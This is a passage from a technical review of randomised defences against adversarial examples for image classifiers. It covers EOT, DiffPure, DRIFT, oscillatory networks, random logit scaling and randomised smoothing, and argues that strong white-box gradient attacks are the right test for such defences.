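| PGD with standard EOT | 70.79 | 33.83 |
| Tailored attack | 6.34 | 29.91 |

The tailored attack differs from standard EOT in three ways. It averages the logits and then computes a margin loss, whereas standard EOT averages the cross-entropies. It also uses a technique from research on transfer attacks, halving the gradient that flows through a ResNet's convolutional blocks to give more weight to the skip connections. Its optimiser, AggMo, keeps six running sums of the gradient's signs, each with a different rate of decay, and steps along their average.

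All three changes strengthened the attack on Imagenette. The attack reduced accuracy to 23 per cent with AggMo but without the new loss, and to 51 per cent with the new loss and the skip-connection technique but no momentum. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower variance, because the objectives whose gradients varied least between draws gave the strongest attacks. The complete attack still needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off.

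The table shows AutoAttack's standard mode. Its "rand" mode left accuracy on Imagenette at 88.62 per cent, less than half a point below the accuracy with no attack. AutoAttack failed partly because it stops at the first wrong answer. But even when Sitawarin and colleagues counted an image as misclassified after a single wrong answer at any point in the standard mode, accuracy was 77.34 per cent, well above the accuracy under ordinary EOT.

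They also tried adversarial training on the randomly transformed images. This raised accuracy under the tailored attack to 8.68 per cent on Imagenette and 41.30 per cent on CIFAR-10. At the same budgets, a deterministic network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues reached 37.10 per cent on Imagenette and 45.30 per cent on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with random transformations therefore gave real robustness on CIFAR-10, but less than adversarial training alone.

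### Learning to tolerate the randomness

A network trained on ordinary photographs makes more mistakes when a defence blurs, crops or recolours them. Designers usually restore accuracy by training the network further on randomly transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. If the network gives the same answer whatever the transformation, the defended classifier behaves exactly like the undefended one, and the same adversarial examples fool both.

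They illustrate this with a single number $x$ that comes from one of two classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$. Within each class, $x$ is normally distributed with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, and the undefended classifier answers with the sign of $x$. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. This shifts the data off centre, and retraining corrects this by subtracting 1. A majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining randomness.

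Setting $\sigma = 1$ and the attacker's budget to 0.5 in their formulas gives these accuracies, in per cent.

| Classifier | Unaltered inputs | Under attack, of those first classified correctly | Under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Noise and retraining | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| Noise, retraining and majority vote | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

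Gao and colleagues measure robustness as in the middle column. By that measure, the noise seems to help, and each repair removes some of the gain. In the last column, which uses the ordinary definition of robust accuracy, the noise never helps. (With a budget above 1, the undefended classifier is right less than half the time under attack, and noise does improve it.) The noise causes errors on inputs near the class boundary, and the middle column then leaves those inputs out. The example supports their claim that the apparent robustness of such defences comes from errors the defence introduces.

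Their experiments with real networks followed the same pattern. They applied up to six BaRT transformations to Imagenette images and attacked a ResNet-34 before and after further training on transformed images. The training raised ordinary accuracy above 90 per cent, and the attacks' success rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 or more, targeted attacks hardly ever succeeded before further training but succeeded much more often after it.

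Gao, Shumailov and colleagues write in their plain-language summary, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, that they can find no evidence that random pre-processing works in the white-box setting. They do not recommend giving up on randomness, and suggest dividing a task into independent subproblems, each sufficient for a correct answer, such as separate frequency bands in speech. An attacker who can't predict which subproblem the classifier will use must then defeat all of them within one perturbation budget.

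### DiffPure

In 2022, Nie and colleagues published DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. They reported 70.64 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack at 8/255.

Computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory or computation. Nie and colleagues instead estimated the gradient by solving a second stochastic differential equation. Liu and Wei describe three later tests by other groups, and the table also includes Liu and Wei's own results from 2025.

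| Test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues: AutoAttack, estimated gradient | 70.64 |
| Later test: PGD with EOT, full gradient | 46.84 |
| Li and colleagues | 45.83 |
| Liu and Wei: PGD with EOT | 59.3 |
| Liu and Wei: attacker knows the noise | 23.7 |
| Another group: attacker knows the noise | 16.8 |

For an attacker who knows only the distribution of the noise, the lowest result is 45.83 per cent, about 25 points below the first claim. Croce and Hein measured a similar figure, 44.04 per cent, for the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017. The two lowest figures assume a stronger attacker, so they estimate a different quantity.

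*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) found a similar drop on ImageNet when it tested DiffPure in front of a ResNet-v2 at 4/255. Accuracy was 67.01 per cent under AutoAttack when the attacker ignored the defence, 40.93 per cent under AutoAttack with EOT, and 36.43 per cent under PGD with EOT. AutoAttack also did less damage than PGD on a transformer, leaving 43.18 per cent compared with 37.55 per cent. This is another reason to distrust AutoAttack's results for randomised classifiers when it is the only attack used.

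Liu and Wei found that DiffPure moves perturbed images further from the originals, whereas Nie and colleagues had thought it worked by moving them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_2$ distance from the originals rose from 1.08 to 3.64. The largest change to any single value grew from 0.031 to 0.316, about ten times the attacker's budget.

DiffPure makes small differences between images much smaller before they reach the classifier, which could make the classifier more robust even without randomness. When Liu and Wei fixed the noise and purified many slightly different versions of one image, the radius of their spread fell from 1.00 to 0.24. This is consistent with DiffPure keeping 16.8 or 23.7 per cent accuracy even against an attacker who knows the noise.

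### DRIFT: making the gradients disagree

EOT works because the gradients for different random draws are partly alike. Guesmi and Shafique designed DRIFT to make them less alike. It puts four small filters in front of a trained network, which stays unchanged, and picks one filter at random each time it classifies an image. Each filter adds a learned correction to the image, computed by two layers of three-by-three convolutions.

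If $g_i$ is the input gradient when the image passes through filter $i$, the "gradient consensus" between two filters is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \left(\frac{g_i^\top g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert_2\,\lVert g_j\rVert_2}\right)^2$$

Training penalises a high consensus, for the filters alone and for the filters combined with the network. Other terms in the training loss preserve ordinary accuracy and improve resistance to PGD examples made for the network without filters. Under PGD with EOT, a ResNet-v2 had 3.70 per cent accuracy when its filters were trained without the consensus penalties, and 53.78 per cent when they were trained with both.

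Guesmi and Shafique sketch a proof that a perturbation made for one filter rarely fools the others when consensus is low, but they square the cosine between $g_i$ and $g_j$ without justification. To first order, a perturbation along $g_i$ raises the loss for filter $j$ in proportion to the cosine itself. At a cosine of 0.3, the consensus is only 0.09, but the loss rises 30 per cent as fast as under an attack made for filter $j$ with the same gradient length.

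More importantly, a white-box attacker can target all four filters at once. Suppose the four gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other, so that consensus is zero. Their average has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ with each of them, so a step along the average raises the loss for every filter, half as fast as a step of the same size along that filter's own gradient. Averaging would fail if the gradients pointed in opposite directions and cancelled out, but DRIFT's training also penalises that arrangement, because the squared cosine is then 1.

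The table gives the ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, of two convolutional networks and two transformers defended with DRIFT, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. VMI-FGSM is an iterative attack by Wang and He that smooths the gradient to improve transfer between models.

| Attack | ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | DeiT-S | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.66 | 80.96 | 82.42 | 80.48 |
| PGD on the bare network | 76.19 | 76.83 | 76.67 | 74.66 |
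| VMI-FGSM on the bare network | 53.44 | 65.00 | 62.49 | 63.90 |
| PGD with BPDA and EOT | 60.19 | 53.68 | 57.22 | 64.17 |
| PGD with EOT | 53.78 | 50.40 | 48.15 | 56.74 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 50.12 | 49.66 | 47.97 | 54.90 |

The figure to report for ResNet-v2 is 50.12 per cent. All the attacks in a column use the same budget against the same classifier, so each result is an upper bound on the same robust accuracy, and the lowest is closest to the true value. The 76.19 per cent is a transfer result, because the attacker doesn't know about the filters.

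The 60.19 per cent comes from an attacker who knows about the filters but uses a worse gradient than necessary. The filters are differentiable, so the attacker does not need BPDA. Replacing their derivative with the identity discards the part of the gradient needed to account for them. Guesmi and Shafique nevertheless give the two BPDA results for ResNet-v2, 60.19 and 58.73 per cent, as their example of robustness to adaptive attacks.

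Even 50.12 per cent is probably too high, because the EOT attacks used only five draws per step. An appendix gives results for ViT-B/16 under PGD with more draws.

| Budget | 5 draws (%) | 10 draws (%) | 20 draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96 | 77.20 | 76.14 |
| 2/255 | 74.55 | 64.50 | 60.79 |
| 4/255 | 57.62 | 44.39 | 38.57 |
| 8/255 | 37.51 | 24.81 | 18.47 |

At 4/255, going from 5 to 20 draws removed 19 points of apparent robustness, and accuracy was still falling. If each further doubling of the draws reduced the size of the drop by the same factor as the last one, accuracy would settle at about 34 per cent. That is a rough extrapolation from three points, all with 40 steps of PGD. (The 81.96 per cent at 1/255 is higher than the network's accuracy with no attack in the main results, so the two experiments must have used different images or different ways of counting.)

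With four filters, an attacker can get the exact average gradient without sampling, by computing one gradient for each filter. This takes four gradients per step, or five if the defence sometimes leaves the image unfiltered. The published attack instead computed five gradients on randomly drawn filters. If the filters are equally likely, five draws miss at least one of them 77 per cent of the time.

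Another experiment in the paper suggests that the five-draw attack performed badly. Guesmi and Shafique ran PGD on one filter at a time and measured accuracy on the other three. For Inception-v3, examples made for the first filter left 58.83, 47.17 and 43.67 per cent. Suppose the attack always succeeds on the filter it was made for. Accuracy over a random choice of filter would then be

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0 + 58.83 + 47.17 + 43.67) = 37.4 \text{ per cent}$$

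which is 12 points lower than under AutoAttack with EOT. The single-filter attack would still match AutoAttack if it left 49 per cent accuracy on its own filter. The same calculation gives 43.9 per cent for ResNet-v2, 41.3 for DeiT-S and 53.9 for ViT-B/16, choosing the most damaging filter for each network. All three are below the published results for AutoAttack.

The VMI-FGSM results also suggest that the white-box evaluation of DRIFT may have been too weak. On ResNet-v2, VMI-FGSM attacks computed on the undefended network reduced accuracy to 53.44 per cent. PGD with full knowledge of the filters reduced it to only 53.78 per cent, although a white-box attack should do clearly better than a transfer attack that ignores the defence.

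Guesmi and Shafique also checked for masked gradients on ViT-B/16, but their checks are weak evidence. They compared the derivative of the loss along random directions with the slope measured from small changes to the image, and found median disagreements of 0.005 to 0.008. Their median gradient had a length of 1.67, so the derivative along a random direction in 150,528 dimensions is typically about $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.004$. The disagreement is therefore as large as the quantity they were checking.

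They also plotted the loss over two random directions and found a smooth surface that varied by only about 0.00005. Random directions are a poor guide to adversarial ones, as Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with noise showed. The plot also averaged 128 draws and used the same sequence of filters at every point, which hides the variation between filters that hinders an attack that uses only five draws.

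The comparison with adversarial training also makes DRIFT look better than it should, because its baseline is weak. The adversarially trained ResNet-v2 in the paper kept 3.12 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas the ResNet-50 on RobustBench keeps 29.22 per cent at the same budget and the 2023 ConvNeXt-B keeps 54.54 per cent. DRIFT is much faster than DiffPure, taking 0.4 milliseconds per image compared with 5 to 17 seconds. A convincing re-test would average over all four filters exactly, use momentum and a margin loss on the averaged logits, and run for many more than 40 steps.

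### Oscillatory predictive learning

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255 for a CIFAR-10 network that was trained without adversarial examples and does not purify its input. The best network on RobustBench in April 2026 had 73.71 per cent robust accuracy, and they estimate that its adversarial training took 358 times as much computation as training their own network.

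Their method, oscillatory predictive learning (OPL), replaces ordinary units with oscillators. In the main version, each oscillator is an arrow of length 1 in the plane. The image and the neighbouring oscillators pull on it, and the network repeatedly turns the arrow towards the pull and resets its length to 1. For example, suppose an arrow points along (1, 0) and the total pull is (0.5, 1). Only the sideways part of the pull, (0, 1), can turn it. Adding this gives (1, 1), and rescaling leaves the arrow at 45 degrees. The network has three blocks of oscillators and updates each block three times.

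The oscillators start in random directions, which makes the classifier random. The network first learns without labels by predicting the features of one altered view of an image from another, then trains on the labels as usual. Habibi and colleagues hope that the coupling between neighbouring oscillators pulls a disturbed one back into alignment.

Their main test used AutoAttack's "rand" mode with 20 draws per step, and they also ran PGD with five restarts and five draws per step. The "rand" mode had been almost ineffective against Sitawarin and colleagues' random transformations. The table gives accuracy for the network, which classifies 86.81 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

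| PGD steps | Accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 79.80 |
| 20 | 77.90 |
| 50 | 76.51 |
| 100 | 76.10 |

Accuracy under PGD was still falling at 100 steps, when it was already half a point below accuracy under AutoAttack. It fell only 0.41 points between 50 and 100 steps, so more PGD steps might not lower it much further. Habibi and colleagues take the steady fall as consistent with informative gradients. Accuracy would probably also fall steadily if the gradients were only partly useful, because an attack that misses most adversarial examples can still find a few more when it runs for longer.

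A transfer attack lowered OPL's accuracy more than either white-box attack did. Habibi and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on OPL, which classified 70.59 per cent of them correctly. An attacker who has OPL's weights can run this attack too, so OPL's robust accuracy is at most that figure. Athalye and colleagues list a transfer attack outperforming a white-box attack as one of five signs of masked gradients. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the accuracy further.

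The transfer results also raise doubts about the benefit of the predictive training.

| Attack at 8/255 | Oscillators alone (%) | With predictive training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.99 | 86.81 | 1.82 |
| AutoAttack, "rand" mode | 64.98 | 76.63 | 11.65 |
| Transfer from ResNet-50 | 67.05 | 70.59 | 3.54 |

Without predictive training, the white-box attack is stronger than the transferred examples, as expected. Predictive training raises accuracy under AutoAttack by almost 12 points but accuracy on the transferred examples by less than 4, and about half of that smaller gain matches the improvement on unaltered images. Predictive training may therefore have done more to make the gradients hard to follow than to make the network robust.

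Habibi and colleagues treat the result for Square Attack, which uses no gradients and left 81.81 per cent accuracy, as evidence against gradient masking. This evidence is weaker than it would be for a deterministic network, because Square Attack keeps a change when the loss improves, and random starting directions make the loss vary even when the image stays the same.

Their experiments with other settings suggest that the measured robustness is fragile. Moving the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised ordinary accuracy to 92.06 per cent but reduced robust accuracy to 0.03 per cent. Two runs listed with the same settings had robust accuracies of 75.85 and 30.13 per cent, although the main result varied by less than a percentage point across five independently trained networks. The listed settings may contain a misprint, or small differences in training may determine whether the standard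 attack works.

One version of OPL starts every oscillator in a fixed direction, which makes the classifier deterministic. It scored 76.81 per cent, so the apparent robustness does not depend on the randomness. This version would also be much easier to re-test, but Habibi and colleagues appear to have used the "rand" protocol for it too. That protocol omits targeted APGD, the most dependable attack in standard AutoAttack. Running standard AutoAttack on the deterministic version, along with transfer attacks from separately trained OPL networks, would be a far more demanding test.

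The comparison with other randomised defences also needs correcting. Habibi and colleagues claim that OPL beats DiffPure by 5.34 points, taking DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack as 71.29 per cent. OPL's accuracy under the transfer attack is already lower than that, and PGD with full gradients had reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 46 per cent years earlier.

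## Why white-box gradient attacks are the test for randomised defences

BaRT and DiffPure lost much of their reported accuracy to attackers who had the weights, computed gradients and averaged them over random draws. Few real attackers work this way, so a designer might fairly ask why such an attack should decide whether a randomised defence works. The case for it rests on four premises, which draw heavily on the advice of Carlini and colleagues:

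1. A defence should hold against an attacker who knows everything about it except the future random draws.
2. One successful attack within the agreed rules refutes a robustness claim, while the failure of a weak attack proves little.
3. Gradients are the most informative cheap guide to a classifier's errors.
4. Randomness can hide errors without removing them, so the attacker has to average it out.

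If these hold, a defence described as white-box robust must keep its claimed accuracy under a strong gradient attack that averages over the randomness. Passing this test does not prove the claim, because a better attack may exist.

### Should a defence hold against someone who knows it?

Cryptographers assume that an opponent knows how a cipher works and lacks only the key. Kerckhoffs set out this principle in 1883, and Carlini and colleagues apply it to classifiers. They think it unreasonable to expect a defence's method to stay secret, even from an attacker who has no access to the weights. In a randomised defence, only the fresh random draws count as secret.

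Critics reply that white-box gradient attacks do not resemble what real attackers do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a gap between attack research and practice. A paper on network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), cites it on the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade an intrusion detector. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues add, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, that researchers often study a model in isolation, when in practice it is part of a larger system.

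The evidence on intrusion detectors only partly applies to images. According to *A No-Defense Defense*, an attacker on a network has no access to gradients, can't freely query the detector, and must work with features that constrain one another. Someone who submits image files can set every pixel separately, and many image services answer queries from anyone. If the service runs a public model, the attacker can also download its weights.

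The objection also doesn't apply when the aim is to learn how badly a system could fail. A car's vision system needs a worst-case test whether or not anyone would attack the car. Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam filter whose attackers can't reach the model calls for a very different evaluation. They also accept that where attacks are unlikely and errors do little harm, a defence may not be worth any loss of ordinary accuracy.

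The objection that white-box attacks are unrealistic limits which claims need a white-box test, but a designer who claims white-box robustness can't use it to dismiss the attack.

### Defences that claim only to slow query attacks

Some designers claim only that their defences protect against attackers who can't see the model's weights. These defences randomise what an attacker learns from each query.

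*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a random positive number $m$ before answering each query. This never changes which class scores highest, so ordinary accuracy stays the same. An attacker who compares scores before and after a small change to the image can't easily tell whether the scores moved because of the change or because of a new $m$. The attacker may know the method and send up to 10,000 queries, but doesn't know $m$.

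They tested this defence and three that add noise, using Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, on a ResNet-18. The table gives the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10, in per cent, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. In the second and third columns of results, the attacker averages several answers at each step. In a similar test without a defence, the attack succeeded on every image, after about 115 queries on average.

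| Defence | 1 answer per step | 5 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the pixels (smaller setting) | 56.76 | 77.36 | 82.70 |
| Noise added to the logits | 56.51 | 66.41 | 69.91 |
| Noise added to internal features | 58.90 | 66.81 | 71.59 |
| Random scaling, $m$ from 0.5 to 10 | 40.48 | 50.50 | 55.48 |
| Random scaling, $m$ from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.34 | 41.22 | 42.53 |

Averaging helps against every defence, but least against random scaling with the wide range. In the threat model that Dashtbani and colleagues describe, the service returns the scaled logits, so an attacker can remove the multiplier $m$ more directly by taking a ratio of logit differences, which cancels it. Suppose the logits are 6, 4 and 1. With $m=3$ the service returns 18, 12 and 3, and with $m=0.5$ it returns 3, 2 and 0.5. In both cases the gap between the top two logits, divided by the gap between the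 first and third, is 0.4. The difference-of-logits-ratio loss is immune to rescaling for the same reason.

An attacker who uses this ratio to guide the search gets a noise-free signal from every query, and should make about as much progress as against the undefended network. If the service returned probabilities instead, their logarithms would give the same ratio, except where a large $m$ had rounded some to zero. The averaging test therefore makes this defence look stronger than it is.

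Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, put the randomness inside a vision transformer. One of their methods swaps the position codes of some patches, another drops patches, and the third drops some coordinates of the queries and keys used in attention. They argue that averaging would not defeat these methods, because the network is so nonlinear that the estimated gradients stay wrong, and because averaging takes too many queries.

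Only the second reason is sound. The average output over all draws is an ordinary function of the image, however nonlinear the network is, and averaging queries gives unbiased estimates of changes in that function. The number of queries is a real obstacle for an attacker who pays per query or risks detection, but not for one with a private copy of the model.

In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) agree that determined attackers can average out the randomness, and propose a deterministic defence instead. It leaves the top class unchanged but adjusts the probabilities so that the gradient an attacker infers from them points away from the true gradient. On a ResNet-18, this reduced Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 99.38 to 30.71 per cent.

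They compared their defence with random scaling and with AAA, an earlier deterministic defence that also returns misleading scores. One of their two adaptive attacks averages answers, and the other, which Dashtbani and colleagues call Pendulum, reverses direction after several steps in a row without progress. Pendulum had raised Square Attack's success against AAA on CIFAR-10 from 45.80 to 81.42 per cent. On an ImageNet transformer, the better of the two attacks succeeded on 40.53 per cent of images against AAA, 36.19 per cent against random scaling, and 30.12 per cent against the new defence.

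The last figure is probably too low, because the ordinary Square Attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget had already succeeded on 33.83 per cent of images for the same network and defence. Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to check that adaptive attacks do better than any others. Unless the two tests used different budgets, these adaptive attacks fail that check, since they succeeded less often than the attack they were meant to improve.

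A claim about query attacks needs a separate test. The attacker should know the method but not the weights or the random draws, and the evaluator should report attack success as a function of the number of queries. The test should include averaging, an attack designed around the way the defence alters the scores, and attacks that don't use scores. Random scaling has no effect on a label-only attack, as Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge, though such an attack typically needs thousands of queries where a score-based attack may need dozens. A transfer attack from a similar public network may need just one query.

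White-box robust accuracy is still worth reporting for these defences, because it measures the protection that remains if the weights leak. Random scaling and the defence by Javeri and colleagues always return the undefended network's top class, so they have exactly its robust accuracy and nobody needs to run the attack on them.

### What a failed attack is worth

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. To refute a claim of robustness, an attacker needs only to produce altered images that fool the classifier within the designers' stated threat model, and anyone can check them. If the designers claim robustness up to an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.5, adversarial examples within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.1 may show that the defence has limited use, but they don't refute the claim.

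One successful attack refutes the claim that a defence works. Failed attacks can't prove the claim, but they do support it, and the more likely the attack was to break a bad defence, the stronger the support. Suppose half of all new defences work as claimed, and no attack breaks those. If an attack breaks 95 per cent of the others, a defence that survives it has about a 95 per cent chance of working. If the attack breaks only 20 per cent of the others, surviving it raises that chance from 50 to just 56 per cent.

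Most of Carlini and colleagues' advice is about making a failed attack more informative. For example, they suggest doubling the number of steps to check whether the attack then fools the classifier on more images. Many white-box attacks converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but a few have needed a million. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a short attack does not represent a weaker attacker.

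They also ask designers to publish their code and trained models. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the 2018 conference defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. A defence may therefore remain unbroken only because nobody has had time to rebuild it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted one paper that re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

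### Why gradients, when other attacks sometimes do better?

One forward and one backward pass give the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value, while estimating the same derivatives one at a time from the model's scores takes thousands of queries. This makes gradients a good place to start, as long as they are informative.

White-box gradient attacks aren't always the best test of a randomised defence. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered the accuracy of the network from Xiao and colleagues more than any gradient attack in AutoAttack. The Boundary Attack uses only predicted labels and often finds perturbations nearly as small as those from the best white-box attacks, although it needs far more queries.

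Such results don't count against white-box testing, because a white-box attacker can run gradient-free attacks too. Carlini and colleagues take these results as a sign of masked gradients. They recommend comparing the two kinds of attack image by image and looking for common features among the images that only the gradient-free attack can break.

Randomised classifiers make this comparison less reliable. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomness was the most common reason for gradient-free attacks to fail. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, analyse why, for a defence that adds small noise to a network's internal features. A random search tries a change and keeps it if the measured loss improves. Let $t$ be the typical effect of the noise on that measurement, divided by the typical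 effect of the change itself. If both effects are normally distributed, as in their linear approximation, the search makes the wrong choice with probability

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan t$$

which is 25 per cent at $t=1$ and 47 per cent at $t=10$, almost a coin toss. Averaging 100 measurements at each point reduces $t$ from 10 to 1, and getting the error rate down to 3 per cent takes 10,000.

A gradient from a single draw is also noisy, but it carries information about every pixel value at once. Square Attack's failure against a randomised defence is therefore weak evidence about whether the gradients are sound. An evaluator can still check the gradients by fixing the random draw and running both Square Attack and a gradient attack on the resulting deterministic network.

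### When randomness removes errors

Random scaling hides errors without removing any. The defence by Nguyen and colleagues is almost as clear an example of this. They assume that the noise leaves the network's average output unchanged, and they count an attack as successful if the average output gives the wrong class. Under those assumptions, as they point out, every adversarial example for the original network is also one for the defended network, and the noise only makes it harder to find. This is consistent with their claim of robustness to query attacks, but it would rule out a claim of white-box robustness.

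The best argument that randomness can do more comes from game theory. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) models defence as a game between a defender and an attacker with opposed interests. It proves that the game has no stable outcome if each player must commit to a single strategy, and that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier does better in the worst case. To build one, the defender trains a second classifier to resist the best attack on the first, then picks between the two at random.

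Suppose a defender has two networks, A and B, and the attacker uses the same method on every image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Defender's choice | Attack made for A | Attack made for B | Attack made for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Always B | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| A 40% of the time, B 60% | 40 | 40 | 30 |

Against the first two attacks, the best single network guarantees 20 per cent accuracy and the mixture guarantees 40. The attacker knows both networks and the odds, and still can't push the mixture's accuracy below 40 per cent with either attack, so the gain does not come from masked gradients. *Randomization matters* also notes that mixing has a drawback, because the defender now has to worry about attacks on the second classifier as well as the first.

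The last column shows why the evaluator has to attack the mixture itself. An attack that targets both networks reduces accuracy to 30 per cent, which is still above 20 per cent but well below the accuracy measured by attacking each network separately. The standard way to look for such an attack is to average the gradients. The theory supports this test because the benefit it predicts is measured against an attacker who knows the probabilities and responds to them.

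How much a defender can gain also depends on whether the attacker is penalised for altering images. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) describes the earlier proof as applying to "regularized adversaries", which means attackers who face such a penalty. An ordinary perturbation budget imposes no penalty as long as the change stays within the limit.

In that case, and with only two classes, a deterministic classifier can always do as well. Let $q(x')$ be the probability that the randomised classifier answers "class 1". Build a deterministic classifier that answers "class 1" whenever $q(x')$ exceeds a fixed threshold $\tau$. For an image of class 1, let $q_{\min}$ be the lowest value of $q$ that the attacker can reach. The randomised classifier is right with probability $q_{\min}$. The deterministic one is right whenever $\tau$ is below $q_{\min}$, which is true for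 a share $q_{\min}$ of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for images of class 0, with the highest value of $q$ in place of the lowest. Averaged over all thresholds, then,

$$\int_0^1 R(\tau)\,d\tau = R_{\text{random}}$$

where $R$ is robust accuracy, so at least one threshold does as well as the randomised classifier.

For example, take one image of each class and two networks, where the attacker can fool either network but not both at once. Choosing a network at random gets each image right half the time. The rule "answer class 1 if either network does" always gets the class 1 image right and the class 2 image wrong, so it also averages 50 per cent.

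The mixture can still be useful. The deterministic rule requires $q(x')$, which may take many draws to estimate, and the proof doesn't extend directly to ten or a thousand classes. Mixing also does better than using A or B alone, as the table shows. But a designer who finds that a randomised defence works should ask whether a fixed combination of the same networks, which is easier to test, would work too.

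### Randomised smoothing: proving robustness instead

Attacks can only lower an estimate of robust accuracy, but a proof can give a lower bound on it. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions on copies of the input with added Gaussian noise, and it comes with such a proof.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and let $p$ be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the leading class. If $p$ is above one half, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

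$$\rho = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the majority answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and the certified radius $\rho$ is 0.64.

A flat class boundary shows where the formula comes from. If the boundary is at distance $d$ from the image, noise fails to cross it with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$. Setting this equal to $p$ and solving for $d$ gives the formula. The general proof establishes that a flat boundary is the worst case: whatever shape the boundary has, moving the image by a distance $s$ can't reduce the probability of the leading class below

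$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{s}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half until $s$ reaches $\rho$.

The true $p$ is unknown, so the defender estimates a lower limit by sampling. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, $p$ is at least 0.933 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the radius for $\sigma=0.5$ is 0.75. With 100,000 copies, again all given the same answer, the limit rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 1.9. Certifying a larger radius therefore takes more computation. More noise increases the radius for a given $p$, but it makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers $p$.

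The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including any that nobody has invented yet. It has several limits:

- It is a statement about $\ell_2$ distance. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.64 covers all $\ell_\infty$ changes only up to about 3/255, and on ImageNet only up to about 0.4/255.
- It applies to the images that the defender has certified. Carlini and colleagues stress that proofs of this kind say nothing about other images.
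- It shows that the answer is stable, not that it is right. Certified accuracy counts only images that are both correctly classified and certified at the chosen budget.
- It describes the majority over all possible noise, while a real system votes over a limited number of copies.

The last limit matters most near the edge of the radius. In the example with $\rho=0.64$, a perturbation of length 0.6 may reduce the probability of the leading class to 0.53. In a vote of 100 copies, that class would then get a strict majority only about 71 per cent of the time. As Lucas and colleagues explain, the published method can decline to answer when the vote is close. This turns many of these errors into refusals.

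Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bound the same quantity from opposite sides:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

A certificate's guarantee applies to the ideal majority vote, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. Suppose a smoothed classifier labels 820 of 1,000 images correctly. The defender certifies 500 of them at the chosen budget, and an attack breaks 150 others. Certified accuracy is then 50 per cent and accuracy under attack is 67 per cent. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, because the remaining 170 correctly labelled images are neither proven safe nor broken.

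Part of such a gap can come from the proof. No attack can change the output of a classifier that gives every image the same answer, yet a test on 100,000 noisy copies would certify it only to a radius of $3.8\sigma$. The formula uses nothing about the network except $p$, so the radius it gives must hold for the worst network with that value.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so ranking a smoothed classifier by the first against another defence by the second is unfair to the smoothed one. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the best defences without proofs often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude better than anything certified. Part of that gap may have reflected real robustness, and part the use of different bounds. A fair comparison would run the same averaged gradient attack on both classifiers at the same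 budget. The attack would also check the certificate, since an adversarial example inside the certified radius that still changes the result of a very large vote would point to a mistake in the code, the proof or the sampling.
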